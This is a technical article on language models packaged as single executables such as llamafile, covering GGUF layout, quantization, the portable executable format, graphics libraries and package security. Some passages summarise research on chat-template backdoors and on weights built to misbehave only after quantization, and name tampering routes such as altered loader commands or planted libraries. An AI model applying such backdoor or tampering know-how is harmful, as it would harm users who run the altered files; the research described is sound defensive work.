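# Language models packaged as self-contained executables, and their security

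## What a self-contained language model program contains

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. Repeating the calculation produces sentences one fragment at a time. Most people use language models over the internet, on computers that belong to companies such as OpenAI or Google. But some developers publish the numbers that make up their models, so anyone with a good enough computer can run those models offline.

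Running a language model locally has usually meant installing software and then downloading a model for it. A *package* is a self-contained executable, a single file that bundles a trained language model with the code needed to run it, so the user doesn't have to install anything. The main example is llamafile, a format and tool from the company Mozilla.ai, whose page *llamafile* describes the result as weights, inference engine and runtime in one file. Mozilla.ai's *Quickstart* guide starts with a 1.77 GB download that contains Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The only setup is to add ".exe" to the file's name on Windows, or to give the file permission to execute on macOS or Linux. Running the file then opens a chat in the terminal window.

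To get a stranger's model packaged as a self-contained executable, the user has to run a stranger's program. The risks depend on what the file contains.

### The parts

Four parts of a package describe the model:

- The weights are the numbers learned in training. Most models have billions of them.
- The architecture metadata records how the weights fit together: the model family, the number of layers, the size of each layer, the longest text the developer used in training.
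- The tokenizer is a numbered list of text fragments, called tokens, with rules for cutting text into them.
- The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model takes as input.

The rest is more ordinary software:

- The inference engine is the code that computes the model's next token from the weights and the text so far. In llamafile this is llama.cpp, an open-source engine that many other local model programs also use.
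- The runtime is the supporting code a program needs from its surroundings, such as the C library (through which a program reaches files, memory and the network) and the software that passes work to a graphics card.
- The interface lets a person or another program send text in and get text out. By default, recent llamafiles start two interfaces at once, as *Running a llamafile* explains: a chat in the terminal and a small web server on port 8080, which a browser on the same machine can open. Other programs can send requests to that server too, in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their own services.

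No self-contained package includes its own operating system or graphics driver. The standard llamafile release includes libraries for running on a graphics card, but only for Linux and Windows machines with Intel-type processors, and those libraries still need a driver on the machine.

The distinction between model and engine matters for security. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) contrasts models with ordinary software, which reaches a device as hardware instructions. A model file holds parameters and a description of the operations to perform on them, and a separate inference engine performs those operations. GGUF, the format inside a llamafile, names the model's architecture (such as "llama" or "falcon") instead of describing the operations, so the engine must already contain code for that architecture. An old engine therefore cannot run a new kind of model.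 A package includes a model and a compatible version of the engine, so the two keep working together for years, but any faults in that version also remain until someone rebuilds the package.

### From a typed line to a printed answer

Suppose a user types "Hello world" into a package that contains SmolLM3-3B, a small model from Hugging Face, which runs the largest website for sharing models.

The interface adds the line to the conversation and passes the conversation to the chat template. The template turns it into one text: the standing instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, the words "Hello world", a marker that closes the turn, and finally a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

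Next, the tokenizer splits this text into tokens and replaces each with its number. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) uses the same example, in which "Hello" becomes 9906 and " world", with its leading space, becomes 1917. The markers also become numbers. The result is a single sequence of integers that contains both the template's text and the user's.

The engine runs the row through the layers of the model. Out comes a score for every token in the vocabulary, which for SmolLM3 means more than 100,000 scores. (Strictly, the model produces such a set of scores at each position in the row. The machine learning author Sebastian Raschka points out that generation uses only the set at the last position, since the others concern text that is already there.) A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

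$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities come to about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

The engine then picks a token. It can always take the most likely one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, perhaps only among the top few. Before the softmax, the engine divides the scores by a setting called temperature, so a low temperature makes the likely tokens even more likely. The selection method and its settings are not part of the weights, so two programs can run identical weights with different settings and print different answers.

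The engine appends the chosen token to the row and starts over. In Raschka's example, the prompt is "Every effort moves you" and the first token generated is a comma, so the next round starts from the prompt plus the comma. The tokenizer turns each new number back into characters, and the interface prints them. The loop ends when the model produces an end-of-answer token, the answer reaches a length limit, or the application applies its own stopping rule.

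The loop explains why a local model seems to take in a long question at once and then type its answer word by word. In the *Quickstart* guide's timings for one request to the small Qwen model, the engine processed 49 prompt tokens in 55 milliseconds and then took 406 milliseconds to generate 52 tokens, about seven times as long per token. The engine can process the prompt's tokens together because they all exist already, but it has to finish each new token before starting the next.

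### The chat template

A model that has learned to chat still only continues text. Its developer trained it on conversations formatted with particular markers, and it answers well when prompts use the same markers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide compares two models descended from Mistral-7B. The format for Mistral's own chat version puts a pair of markers around each user message, while Zephyr-7B's puts a marker naming the speaker before each message. Either model would do drastically worse with the wrong markers, according to the guide. If the final marker, which opens the assistant's turn, is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

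So each model needs its own template, and it makes sense to store it alongside the weights. A fixed form with blanks can't handle optional instructions, long histories, tool use and images, so developers write templates in Jinja2, a language with conditions, loops and text operations. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe templates as executable programs that run on every call to the model and shape its input before the user's words reach it. They write a distributed model as a pair $(\theta, \mathcal{T})$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\mathcal{T}$ is the template. Changing either one can change what the model does, so someone can alter its behavior by replacing $\mathcal{T}$ without changing any weights.

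### The layout of a GGUF file

GGUF is the single-file model format of llama.cpp. PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats, dates it to August 2023 in its entry *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*. It has since become the usual way to share models for home use. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 and put the format's share of quantized models there at about 89.5%.

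The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, takes its name from the calculation library underneath llama.cpp. It lays a file out in this order (a tensor is a block of weights arranged in rows and columns, or in more dimensions; each layer of a model has several):

| Region | Contents |
|---|---|
| Start of header | The letters "GGUF" (4 bytes), the format version, now 3 (4 bytes), the number of tensors (8 bytes), the number of metadata entries (8 bytes) |
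| Metadata | Named entries, each with a key, a type code and a value |
| Tensor descriptions | For each tensor: its name, its dimensions, how it encodes numbers, and where its data begins |
| Padding | Zero bytes up to the next multiple of the alignment, normally 32 |
| Tensor data | The weights |

The metadata holds everything in a model except the weights. `general.architecture` gives the model family, `llama.block_count` gives the number of layers in a Llama model, `tokenizer.ggml.tokens` lists the vocabulary, and `tokenizer.chat_template` holds the chat template's source code as a string. Tensor names follow a convention in which `blk.0.attn_q.weight` is the attention query matrix in the first layer.

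GGUF pads its tensor data for speed. An operating system can map a file into memory, which lets a program use the contents without copying them first, and this works best when each tensor starts at an address that is a multiple of a fixed number of bytes. Mapping also works when the GGUF data is stored uncompressed inside a larger file, and llamafile depends on this.

Two features of the layout matter for security. First, the file contains many counts, lengths and positions. Each string begins with its length, each array begins with its number of elements, and each tensor description contains a pointer into the data. A program that reads the file without checking these values can read or write memory it should not touch. Second, the entries for a model's origin, such as `general.author`, `general.quantized_by` and `general.source.url`, are plain text. Whoever writes the file fills them in,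 and nothing in the format ties an entry to the person it names. llama.cpp's own conversion tool has an option for overriding metadata entries, which has legitimate uses.

### Quantization and the size of a package

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits, so that the model is smaller and cheaper to run. The size of the weights follows from simple arithmetic:

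bytes = parameters × bits per weight / 8

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter (8 billion × 16 / 8 bytes) and 4.5 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter (8 billion × 4.5 / 8 bytes). Most laptops can't hold the 16 GB version in memory, but many can hold the smaller one.

A figure like 4.5 bits looks odd, since nobody can store half a bit. It is an average. The commonest method in GGUF files is the family of "k-quants", and Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, set out how it works. The method takes weights in groups of 256, called superblocks, and divides each into subblocks, which for 4-bit types means eight subblocks of 32 weights. Every subblock gets a scale and an offset, and each weight in it becomes a whole number $Q$, from 0 to 15 when there are four bits. To get a weight back, the engine computes

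$$x \approx Q \times \text{scale} + \text{offset}$$

If a subblock has a scale of 0.02 and an offset of −0.15, a weight of 0.037 lies 9.35 steps above the offset. The method rounds this to 9, and the engine decodes it as 0.03. Rounding saves space but introduces an error of 0.007 here, so the method searches for scales and offsets that keep such errors small.

The scales and offsets also take up space. In the main 4-bit type, a superblock of 256 weights has eight scales and eight offsets of 6 bits each, plus two 16-bit numbers that apply to the whole superblock. These add 96 + 32 = 128 bits, or half a bit per weight, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight.

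The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool gives measurements for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 8.03 billion parameters, and these allow a check on the formula. (A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a GB.)

| Type | Bits per weight | Size by the formula | Measured size | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 16.00 | 14.96 GiB | 14.96 GiB | 29 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 GiB | 7.95 GiB | 51 |
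| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 GiB | 4.58 GiB | 72 |
| IQ4_XS | 4.46 | 4.17 GiB | 4.17 GiB | 78 |

The figures agree closely, although Q4_K_M comes out above 4.5 bits because it keeps some layers at higher precision. People also quantize for speed, which the last column shows. Generating a token requires reading nearly all of the weights, so a smaller model answers faster. Quantization loses some accuracy, and how much depends on the quantization type and the model. Guyomard and colleagues stress that quantization is not a security mechanism, because anyone with the whole numbers and their scales can calculate the approximate original weights.

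The formula covers only the weights, which make up nearly all of the package for an 8-billion-parameter model but not for a very small one. Qwen3.5-0.8B at 8.5 bits per weight should need about 0.85 GB, but its llamafile takes up 1.77 GB. Most of the difference is probably the graphics libraries and the component that lets this model accept images.

Windows cannot run an executable larger than 4 GB, and 8 billion parameters stored at 4.5 bits each exceed that limit even without any program code. According to *Pre-built llamafiles*, almost all of the project's older examples are too large for Windows, and one is 30 MB below the limit.

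### What is and is not a package

People have several other ways to get answers from a model, and they differ in what has to be on the machine beforehand.

| Form | What the user gets | What the machine must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Package | One program file with model and engine | An operating system, and a driver if a graphics card is to help |
| Bare model file | Weights, metadata, tokenizer and template | An inference engine |
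| Container image | A snapshot of a small file system, with the engine, its libraries and perhaps the model | Container software such as Docker |
| Installed model runner | A program that downloads and manages models | The runner, after installation |
| Hosted service | Answers | A network connection and a browser or other client |

Ollama, a popular model runner, stores the GGUF weights, the licence and the prompt template as separate files. A manifest file lists them by their SHA-256 digests, which are fingerprints computed from their contents. A self-contained package holds the same components in one file with one digest, so changing a single word of the template changes the digest of the whole package.

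As a working test, a language model program is self-contained if a single file holds both the weights and the engine, and the operating system can start that file as a program without another application to interpret it.

Google's Chrome browser is an installed model runner that comes with its own model. It isn't a self-contained package, because the model's weights are in a separate file from the browser code that runs them. Chrome downloads this file, which is called weights.bin and takes up several gigabytes, to desktop computers by default, as Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reported after rumours that it was a virus. The file holds Gemini Nano, a small Google model that Chrome uses for scam detection, among other things. As with a package, the user installs nothing extra, and they may not know the model is there.

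Mozilla.ai also offers the llamafile program without weights, which Windows users need for anything above 4 GB. The user downloads a GGUF file separately and names it when starting the program. *Running a llamafile* treats the two arrangements as equivalent, and they do give the same answers. Under the definition, however, the separate program is only a launcher, because it does not contain a model. The difference matters in practice because a user must accept or reject a package as a whole, but with two files can get the program from Mozilla.ai and the weights from somebody else, and can check or replace either one separately.

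In 2024 Søren Fuglede Jørgensen, who publishes as fuglede, released *llama.ttf*, a font that contains a language model and an engine to run it. The font relies on HarfBuzz, a library that many applications use to choose and place the shapes of letters. HarfBuzz can run small programs stored in fonts, but only if it was built with that feature switched on. According to its documentation, *wasm-shaper.md*, it then passes any font with a table named `Wasm` to the component that runs these programs. Willison's *llama.ttf* describes a demonstration in which Jørgensen types "Once upon a time" and a long row of exclamation marks, and the marks turn into a story. Copying the text out gives the exclamation marks back, because the font changes only how they are drawn. The model has 15 million parameters, for which the formula gives 60 MB at 32 bits per weight, the size of the font file.

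In 2025, the developer EvanZhouDev similarly packaged a language model in a PDF. The project, *llm.pdf*, translates llama.cpp into a form of JavaScript and stores both it and a GGUF model in the document as text. A PDF reader that runs JavaScript will then run the model. A model with 135 million parameters takes around five seconds per token.

Both files contain an engine and weights, so they pass the half of the test that Chrome's file fails. They fail the other half because a font or a PDF does nothing until an application opens it. Every program needs something to start it, but this difference affects the risk. Code in a font or a PDF runs inside the application that opened it, under whatever limits that application sets. A package normally runs as a separate program, with the permissions of the user who started it.

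### Who makes a package, and who attacks whom

A packaged model involves four parties. The model developer trains the model and releases its weights. The packager converts and quantizes the weights, adds an engine and builds the executable. The distributor hosts the file, and the user runs it. In the *Quickstart* guide's example, these are Alibaba, Mozilla.ai, Hugging Face and whoever downloads the file. One party can fill several roles, as Google does with Gemini Nano in Chrome.

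The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, often does not know the person who packages it. Fogel and colleagues note that large developers mostly release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the quantized files that people run. A user with good reason to trust the developer may therefore have no reason to trust the volunteer who made the file.

*Tampering* means changing a package's code, metadata or weights after its original author released them. The victim is the user. The attacker can be a packager, a distributor, or an outsider who republishes an altered copy under a plausible name. Fogel and colleagues study the outsider, who needs only the ability to upload files where people will download them. Harm can also begin before packaging. Egashira and colleagues consider a developer who publishes weights that behave well at full precision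 but badly after quantization. An honest packager who quantizes them then passes the bad behaviour on to users. This is not strictly tampering, since nobody altered the release, but the user is still harmed.

In *extraction*, the attacker is a user who recovers the weights of a model that the developer wanted people to run but not copy. The weights can be recovered from the package or from the machine's memory. Guyomard and colleagues studied SafetyCore, an Android service from Google that detects nudity in images on the phone itself. They found its model among the service's downloaded files and used it to construct images that fool the detector. Gemini Nano is exposed in the same way, because its weights are stored on users' own disks. Extraction is hardly a concern for an open-weight model, because the developer has already given the weights away.

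*Misuse* occurs when a user uses a model that works as its developer intended to harm other people, for instance by writing fraudulent messages. The user doesn't have to change the package or steal a secret. The victims have usually never seen the package. The developer and the packager may object, but they cannot monitor the program or switch it off because it runs on the user's machine.

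## How one file can hold a model and run on several operating systems

A program normally runs on one operating system and one kind of processor. Windows, macOS and Linux each require a different header at the start of an executable, and each has its own calls for reaching files, memory and the network. Most PCs have Intel or AMD chips, which use the AMD64 instruction set, while recent Macs and Raspberry Pi computers have ARM64 chips. Developers therefore usually publish a separate download for each combination of operating system and processor. A llamafile is a single download that contains a model and runs on six operating systems and both instruction sets.

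### A short history

The method is older than llamafile. In *αcτµαlly pδrταblε εxεcµταblε*, Justine Tunney (2020) reported that the first bytes of a Windows program can also form a valid line of a Unix shell script, which is a text file of commands. She named the resulting format Actually Portable Executable, or APE, and wrote a C library for it, Cosmopolitan Libc, so that programmers could compile a C program once and run the result almost anywhere.

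In November 2023 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, released llamafile, which Tunney had developed by combining Cosmopolitan with llama.cpp. In *Introducing llamafile*, Hood and Tunney promised that a given set of weights would now stay usable "forever". By April 2024 llamafile was one of Mozilla's three most-favorited repositories on GitHub, according to *Llamafile's progress, four months in* (2024). That ranking is the only adoption figure from Mozilla itself.

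Mozilla.ai later took over the code. According to *llamafile Returns*, it needed refactoring by then before it could use newer features of llama.cpp. That work led to version 0.10.0, which Help Net Security's *Llamafile, Mozilla’s portable LLM runner, gets GPU support and a rebuilt core* covered in March 2026. *llamafile Reloaded* says the developers started again from a portable build of llama.cpp and then added llamafile's own features back, but had not restored all of them by the release. Six more versions came out between the end of May and December. Local Model Watch's *llamafile v0.10.7公開* (2026) dates the latest, 0.10.7, to 5 December 2026, Japanese time.

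### The opening bytes

From front to back, a llamafile looks roughly like this:

| Part of the file | What uses it |
|---|---|
| The characters `MZqFpD='` and the Windows headers | Windows, to start the program |
| Shell commands | The shell on Linux, macOS and the BSD systems |
| A small loader program | The same systems, to put the main program into memory |
| llama.cpp, compiled for AMD64 and again for ARM64 | The processor |
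| ZIP entries, including the GGUF model | llama.cpp, once it is running |
| The ZIP directory | llama.cpp and any ordinary ZIP tool |

It is a polyglot file, meaning one file that is valid in several formats at once.

Windows checks that a program file starts with the characters "MZ", which mark the old DOS format from which the Windows format descends. It then reads a number stored 60 bytes into the file, which gives the position of the Windows header. Windows ignores most of the bytes between "MZ" and that header, so they can hold something else.

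A Unix shell interprets the same characters as the start of a command. `MZqFpD=` sets a variable, and the single quote after it opens text that ends at the next single quote. The shell therefore reads the whole Windows header as the value of an unused variable, and the real commands begin after the closing quote. Hackaday (2026) described the principle for a file that works as a Windows program, a Linux program and a web page, saying that each system skips the others' parts as garbage.

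The kernel, the core of a Unix system, recognizes its own program format and scripts whose first line names an interpreter. An APE file is neither, so the kernel refuses it. The shell then tries to run the file as a script, a convention that dates from the 1970s, when scripts had no such first line. The POSIX rules for shells had to change slightly to allow binary data in scripts, and Tunney credits Jilles Tjoelker, a FreeBSD developer, with helping to make that change. Zsh, a popular shell, failed to run APE files until a fix in early 2021.

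A file that is valid in two formats can also run as the wrong one. Windows includes a Linux environment, the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which by default passes Windows programs to Windows. An APE file started in WSL may therefore run as a Windows program on a Linux file system and produce puzzling errors. In *APE Loader*, Tunney (2022) advises turning off the kernel feature responsible if other fixes fail. Linux users can also use that feature to register `MZqFpD` as the mark of an APE file, so that the kernel passes such files directly to the APE loader without using the shell. An early llamafile README on GitHub lists the commands.

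### The loader

On Windows, the header points directly to the AMD64 build of llama.cpp. The other systems need an extra step because the file contains the right code for them but does not begin with the header their kernels require.

Tunney's first solution was for the program to rewrite itself. The shell commands wrote a Linux-style header over the start of the file and then ran the file again. This worked, but running a copy once on Linux turned it into a Linux program, so its digest no longer matched that of the download.

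Since 2022 the format has used a small loader named `ape`, and the file on disk stays as it was:

1. If the loader is not already installed, the shell commands copy it out of the llamafile into the temporary directory. If the system defines no temporary directory, they use the home directory, and failing that the current one.
2. The loader searches the first 4,096 bytes of the llamafile for the command that used to overwrite the header. It decodes the header from that command and applies it to a private copy in memory.
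3. The header lists which parts of the file hold code and data. The loader maps these into memory and starts llama.cpp.

The loader was 4 KB in 2022 and is 8 KB according to the project's *Technical details*. It adds almost no delay. In Tunney's measurements, a tiny APE program took about half a millisecond to start and finish when launched through the shell, compared with a fifth of a millisecond with the self-rewriting method. The shell commands run with the user's permissions before any llama.cpp code does, so a malicious change to them would take effect first.

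Users can permanently convert an APE file to their system's native format through a process called assimilation. Some programs require it, such as those that run with another user's privileges.

### One program for six systems

Once the code is in memory, it must also make requests in the form the operating system expects. To create a file, for example, a program passes the operating system a flag whose value is 64 on Linux and 512 on macOS. An ordinary compiler writes one of these numbers into the program. Cosmopolitan makes the flag a variable, and start-up code sets it to the right value for the current system. Tunney found that this required very few changes to existing C programs. The main exception is code that needs such a number to be fixed at compile time.

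Cosmopolitan is also part of the program file, so a llamafile does not depend on the machine's C library. This is why one file can run on Linux distributions going back to about 2007. *Supported Systems* also lists macOS and FreeBSD, as well as Windows 10 and later, NetBSD and OpenBSD on AMD64 only.

Tunney argued that the format would last because it relies on numbers that operating systems cannot change without breaking their own software. The list of supported systems mostly bears this out, but it includes OpenBSD only up to version 7.4.

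Different instruction sets need different machine code, and no library can get around that. The developers simply compile llama.cpp twice and include both results. The AMD64 build has a further complication, because newer chips have faster instructions for the multiplications that take up most of a language model's running time. llamafile contains several versions of those routines and picks one when it runs. The minimum is a set of instructions named AVX. (*Supported Systems* gives 2006 as the approximate cut-off for Intel chips, which looks like a leftover from an earlier requirement, since Intel's first chips with AVX came out in 2011.)

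The same Qwen3.5-0.8B file that runs on a PC also runs on a Raspberry Pi 5 without a graphics card. It generates about 8 tokens per second there, according to the project's own measurement, which Help Net Security reported.

### Finding the weights and mapping them into memory

Once llama.cpp is running, it opens the llamafile a second time, now as a ZIP archive. ZIP is suitable because a ZIP reader starts at the end of the file, where a directory gives the position of each entry, so other data can come before the archive. The original ZIP format stores sizes as 32-bit numbers, so entries of 4 GB or more need an extension called ZIP64, which most ZIP tools support. Users can list the contents of a llamafile with such a tool and copy out the GGUF model.

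llama.cpp then maps the model into memory. When a program reads a file in the ordinary way, the operating system copies the contents from the disk into memory that the program has set aside. With mapping, the operating system only reserves a range of addresses and notes that they correspond to the file. The first time the program uses an address in that range, the system fetches the surrounding block of the file, called a page. A page is 4,096 bytes on most PCs and 16,384 on Apple's own chips.

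Mapping a file of many gigabytes takes almost no time, so *Technical details* describes a llamafile as starting inference within milliseconds. The first token can take longer, however, because generating it uses nearly all of the weights, and the system must first fetch nearly all of the pages from disk. For 4.5 GB of weights on a disk that reads 3 GB per second, this takes about a second and a half. A second start soon afterwards is much faster, because the system usually still has the pages in memory.

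Two running copies of the same llamafile can also share one set of memory pages. If memory runs short, the system can drop pages and fetch them again later. A model larger than the available memory can therefore still run, but very slowly, because it needs the dropped pages again for the next token.

With mapping, the engine has to calculate with the bytes exactly as they are on the disk, so the packager stores the model uncompressed in the archive. Mapping also requires the model to begin on a page boundary.

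Suppose the program and the ZIP headers took up exactly 1,000,000 bytes and the model followed immediately. A mapping has to start at a multiple of the page size, which is 16,384 bytes on an Apple chip. The last multiple before the model is 61 × 16,384 = 999,424, so the model would begin 576 bytes into the first mapped page. The main processor could handle this because 576 is a multiple of 32, the alignment that GGUF needs. But Metal, Apple's system for running calculations on the graphics processor, can use existing memory without copying it only if the memory starts on a page boundary. The packaging tool therefore inserts 15,808 bytes of padding so that the model begins at 62 × 16,384 = 1,015,808.

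No existing ZIP tool had an option to align the model's weights to memory page boundaries, so the llamafile developers wrote about 500 lines of code to insert the files themselves. Alignment helps mainly on Macs, where the graphics processor and the main processor share one memory, so the graphics processor can use the weights without copying them. A separate graphics card has its own memory, and the weights must be copied there anyway.

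### Graphics cards

A graphics card can run a language model many times faster than the main processor, but graphics card support is the hardest thing to fit into a portable file. Cosmopolitan depends on *static linking*, which copies library code into the program when the developer builds it. Graphics drivers, however, need *dynamic linking*, which loads library code from the user's machine when the program runs. The drivers must match the user's card and operating system, and they rely on the system's own C library, so a developer cannot copy them into the program in advance.

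The first llamafiles supported graphics processors by including source code in the ZIP archive, with `ggml-metal.m` for Apple's processors and `ggml-cuda.cu` for Nvidia's. When the user started the program, it looked for a compiler on the machine, used it to build the source into a library for that particular card, and loaded the library. An attacker who altered the source in the archive would therefore have changed the code that ran.

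Loading the library was difficult because it and the program were built for different C libraries. *Technical details* describes a workaround in which llamafile has the machine's compiler build a tiny helper program in the ordinary way for that system. llamafile then maps the helper into its own memory and starts it, and the system's C library loads the graphics libraries as it would for any program. The helper then jumps back into llamafile. The process now contains two C libraries, which differ even in which processor register they use to point to a thread's private data. On AMD64, Cosmopolitan works around this by rewriting the program's machine code in memory, which takes about a millisecond.

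Compiling the code on the user's computer fitted it exactly to the graphics card. But the user needed a compiler and, for Nvidia cards on Linux, Nvidia's developer toolkit, a heavy requirement for people who chose the program because it needs no installation. On Windows, the project began supplying precompiled libraries early on. The version 0.5 notes in Mozilla's *Releases* mention one for AMD cards alongside an existing one for Nvidia.

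*Technical details* still describes compilation on the user's machine as the general method, but by late 2026 llamafile does this only on Macs. On first use, it compiles a small Metal module with Apple's command-line developer tools, which the user must have installed, and keeps the result for later. On Windows and Linux, according to *Supported Systems*, llamafile now looks for ready-made graphics libraries instead of compiling them. These libraries support Nvidia's CUDA, AMD's ROCm, and Vulkan, which works across many makes of card. The releases include the CUDA and Vulkan libraries, and owners of AMD cards can download the ROCm one separately. llamafile searches the folder that contains the executable before the executable itself, so people can substitute a library they have built. This also lets anyone who can put a file in that folder supply code for the program to run.

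A compiler may still be necessary on Linux, though. Brethof AI, a small software vendor that also tests other developers' tools, tried version 0.10.6 on a clean Linux system with an Nvidia card for its *llamafile (web chat) review*. llamafile used the card only after the reviewers installed a C compiler, which none of the installation guides mentioned. Until then it had silently used the main processor. The compiler was probably needed to build the helper program that loads the graphics code, even though that code now comes ready-made. This was one test on one machine, but Local Model Watch's list of changes in 0.10.7 includes nothing that would obviously remove the requirement.

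Ready-made libraries also make the program much bigger. The llamafile engine that Willison downloaded on the day of release (*llamafile is the new best way to run an LLM*, 2023) took up 4.45 MB. The 0.10.6 program that Brethof AI tested took up 351 MB, about 79 times as much, and neither included a model. *Building DLLs* lists 717 MB for a CUDA library built for Windows in March 2026, 503 MB for ROCm and 31 MB for Vulkan. To save space, the CUDA library in the releases leaves out the code for the "IQ" family of quantization types, so the main processor handles layers that use them. The library also supports only Nvidia cards from the Turing generation (2018) onward. Owners of older cards have to try Vulkan or build a library themselves, whereas the old method would have compiled one for their card.

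### What fits into 4 GB

The 4 GB limit on Windows executables comes from the program format, which records sizes and positions as 32-bit numbers. These end just below $2^{32}$, or about 4.295 billion. If weights filled the entire file at 4.5 bits each, it could hold

$$\frac{2^{32} \times 8}{4.5} \approx 7.6 \text{ billion parameters}$$

The program itself takes 351 MB, which leaves room for 7.0 billion parameters, or about 6.5 billion in the popular Q4_K_M type at 4.89 bits each. A Windows user can therefore get a model of about 7 billion parameters at most in one file at this precision. Willison's 2023 walkthrough used a package of LLaVA 1.5, an image-reading model with 7 billion parameters, that came to 4.29 GB and only just fitted. Mozilla.ai's ready-made llamafiles for version 0.10.0 go up to 19 GB.

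Using fewer bits per weight lets a larger model fit in a file of a given size. For example, version 0.10.5 of llamafile, from August 2026, added support for Ternary Bonsai 27B, which the company PrismML made from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Every weight in its language model is −1, 0 or +1, multiplied by a scale shared with neighboring weights. The announcement, *llamafile v0.10.5*, gives the model's size as around 6 GB on disk.

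That is too low. A choice among three equally likely values carries $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits of information, so 27 billion such weights need at least

$$\frac{27 \times 10^9 \times 1.585}{8} \approx 5.3 \text{ GB}$$

before counting the scales. Reaching this minimum would require very tight packing. The engine currently gives each weight a slot of two bits, which could hold four values, and one of the four goes unused. The table compares the formula with the sizes in PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* and PrismML's *Bonsai 27B*.

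| Storage of the 27 billion weights | Bits per weight | Size by the formula | PrismML's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary, ideal packing, one 16-bit scale per 128 weights | 1.71 | 5.8 GB | 5.9 GB (not a real file) |
| Ternary in 2-bit slots, one scale per 128 weights | 2.125 | 7.17 GB | 7.17 GB |
| Ternary in 2-bit slots, one scale per 64 weights | 2.25 | 7.59 GB | 7.59 GB |
| One-bit version, one scale per 128 weights | 1.125 | 3.80 GB | 3.53 GiB (3.79 GB) |

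The announcement's figure evidently comes from the first row. The file in the third row uses llama.cpp's own packing, so it is probably the one a llamafile user needs. It is more than a quarter larger than the announced figure.

No ternary version of the 27-billion-parameter model can fit under the 4.295 GB Windows limit, even with ideal packing, because the 351 MB program leaves room for at most 1.17 bits per weight. The one-bit version fits with about 150 MB to spare, but only without image input, which needs a further component. It is also less accurate. PrismML reports an average of 76.1 on 15 benchmarks for the one-bit model, 80.5 for the ternary one and 85.1 for the 16-bit original.

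Windows users who want a larger model can keep the weights in a separate file or run the llamafile inside WSL, where Linux's rules apply.

### Other ways to package a model

Keeping the weights in a separate file, as the llamafile launcher does, is the more common design, and llama.cpp's own distribution uses it. Willison ran the 4.45 MB engine on a 13 GB GGUF file he already had, without converting it. Limits on executable size don't apply to the weights, because they are only data, and the user can update the engine without downloading the weights again.

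That last advantage matters because engines change quickly. Older llamafiles could not load Ternary Bonsai 27B because the llama.cpp inside them predated its format, and the developers updated llama.cpp three times in two weeks to prepare version 0.10.5. Version 0.10.7 later fixed a memory error that a tall, narrow image could trigger in the terminal chat. Someone who runs ten models with one separate program can get that fix with a single download, while someone with ten packages has to download all ten again, and only after the packagers have rebuilt them.

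If the model is in a separate file, the user loses the guarantee that it and the program belong together, and the model file may go missing when somebody copies the program to another computer. Willison's favorite thing about llamafile was that a single file on a USB stick would keep working without a network. A package also fixes the engine version, which helps a researcher repeat an experiment years later.

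KoboldCpp, another program based on llama.cpp, puts the engine, its libraries and a web interface for chat and story-writing into a single executable, but the user normally supplies the GGUF file. Its developers build a separate version for each operating system, so users must pick the right download. These builds avoid the extra steps that APE files need to start on Unix, and they link graphics libraries in the ordinary way. The standard executable is a wrapped Python program that unpacks its libraries into a temporary folder each time it starts. This is tolerable for a few hundred megabytes of libraries but would be a poor way to deliver many gigabytes of weights, which mapping handles well.

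A third design compiles the weights into the program as constants. The developer either converts the model file into a long list of numbers in the source code or has the build tools insert its bytes directly. This is standard practice on microcontrollers, the tiny computers inside appliances and sensors, which often have no file system from which to load a model. Google's TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, for example, uses models in this form. If there is an operating system, it maps the weights into memory with the rest of the program. If the developer also fixes the model's structure in the code, the program doesn't need code for reading model files and so avoids the bugs such code can contain.

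The method scales badly. Each byte written as text in source code, such as "0x3f,", takes five characters, so 1 GB of weights becomes 5 GB of source for the compiler to process. Inserting the bytes directly avoids that, but compilers for AMD64 require by default that a program's code and fixed data lie within 2 GB of each other, so a larger model needs special settings. The Windows limit still applies. Changing the model requires rebuilding the program. Ordinary ZIP tools can no longer show the file's contents, which makes the weights slightly harder to copy out and harder for an honest user to inspect.

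## When the program part of a package is malicious

However a developer combines a model and its engine into one file, the user ends up starting a program. The basic security argument about packages follows from this:

1. A package is a program.
2. A program can do whatever the user who starts it can do.
3. So anyone who can change a package before the user starts it can do whatever that user can do.

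A malicious package can harm its user without exploiting a bug. If somebody adds code that sends the user's files to a stranger, a computer that is working properly will send them. Microsoft's original *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, from 2000, covers problems of this kind, which "don't result from product flaws" and which no software vendor can patch.

Desktop operating systems mostly give permissions to users, not to individual programs, so a program can generally do whatever its user can do. A language model that Alice starts can open Alice's files, just as her text editor can. The first law in the current version of Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* is that once a bad actor has talked you into running their program, "it's not solely your computer anymore". The word "solely", which was missing from the older wording, makes the law more accurate. *Revisiting the 10 Immutable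 Laws of Security, Part 1*, also from Microsoft, explains that Windows 98 gave every program full control of the machine, while Windows NT could hold a program to its user's permissions, unless that user was an administrator. With an ordinary user's permissions, a program can't replace the operating system, but it can read that user's documents and saved passwords, which are usually what a thief wants.

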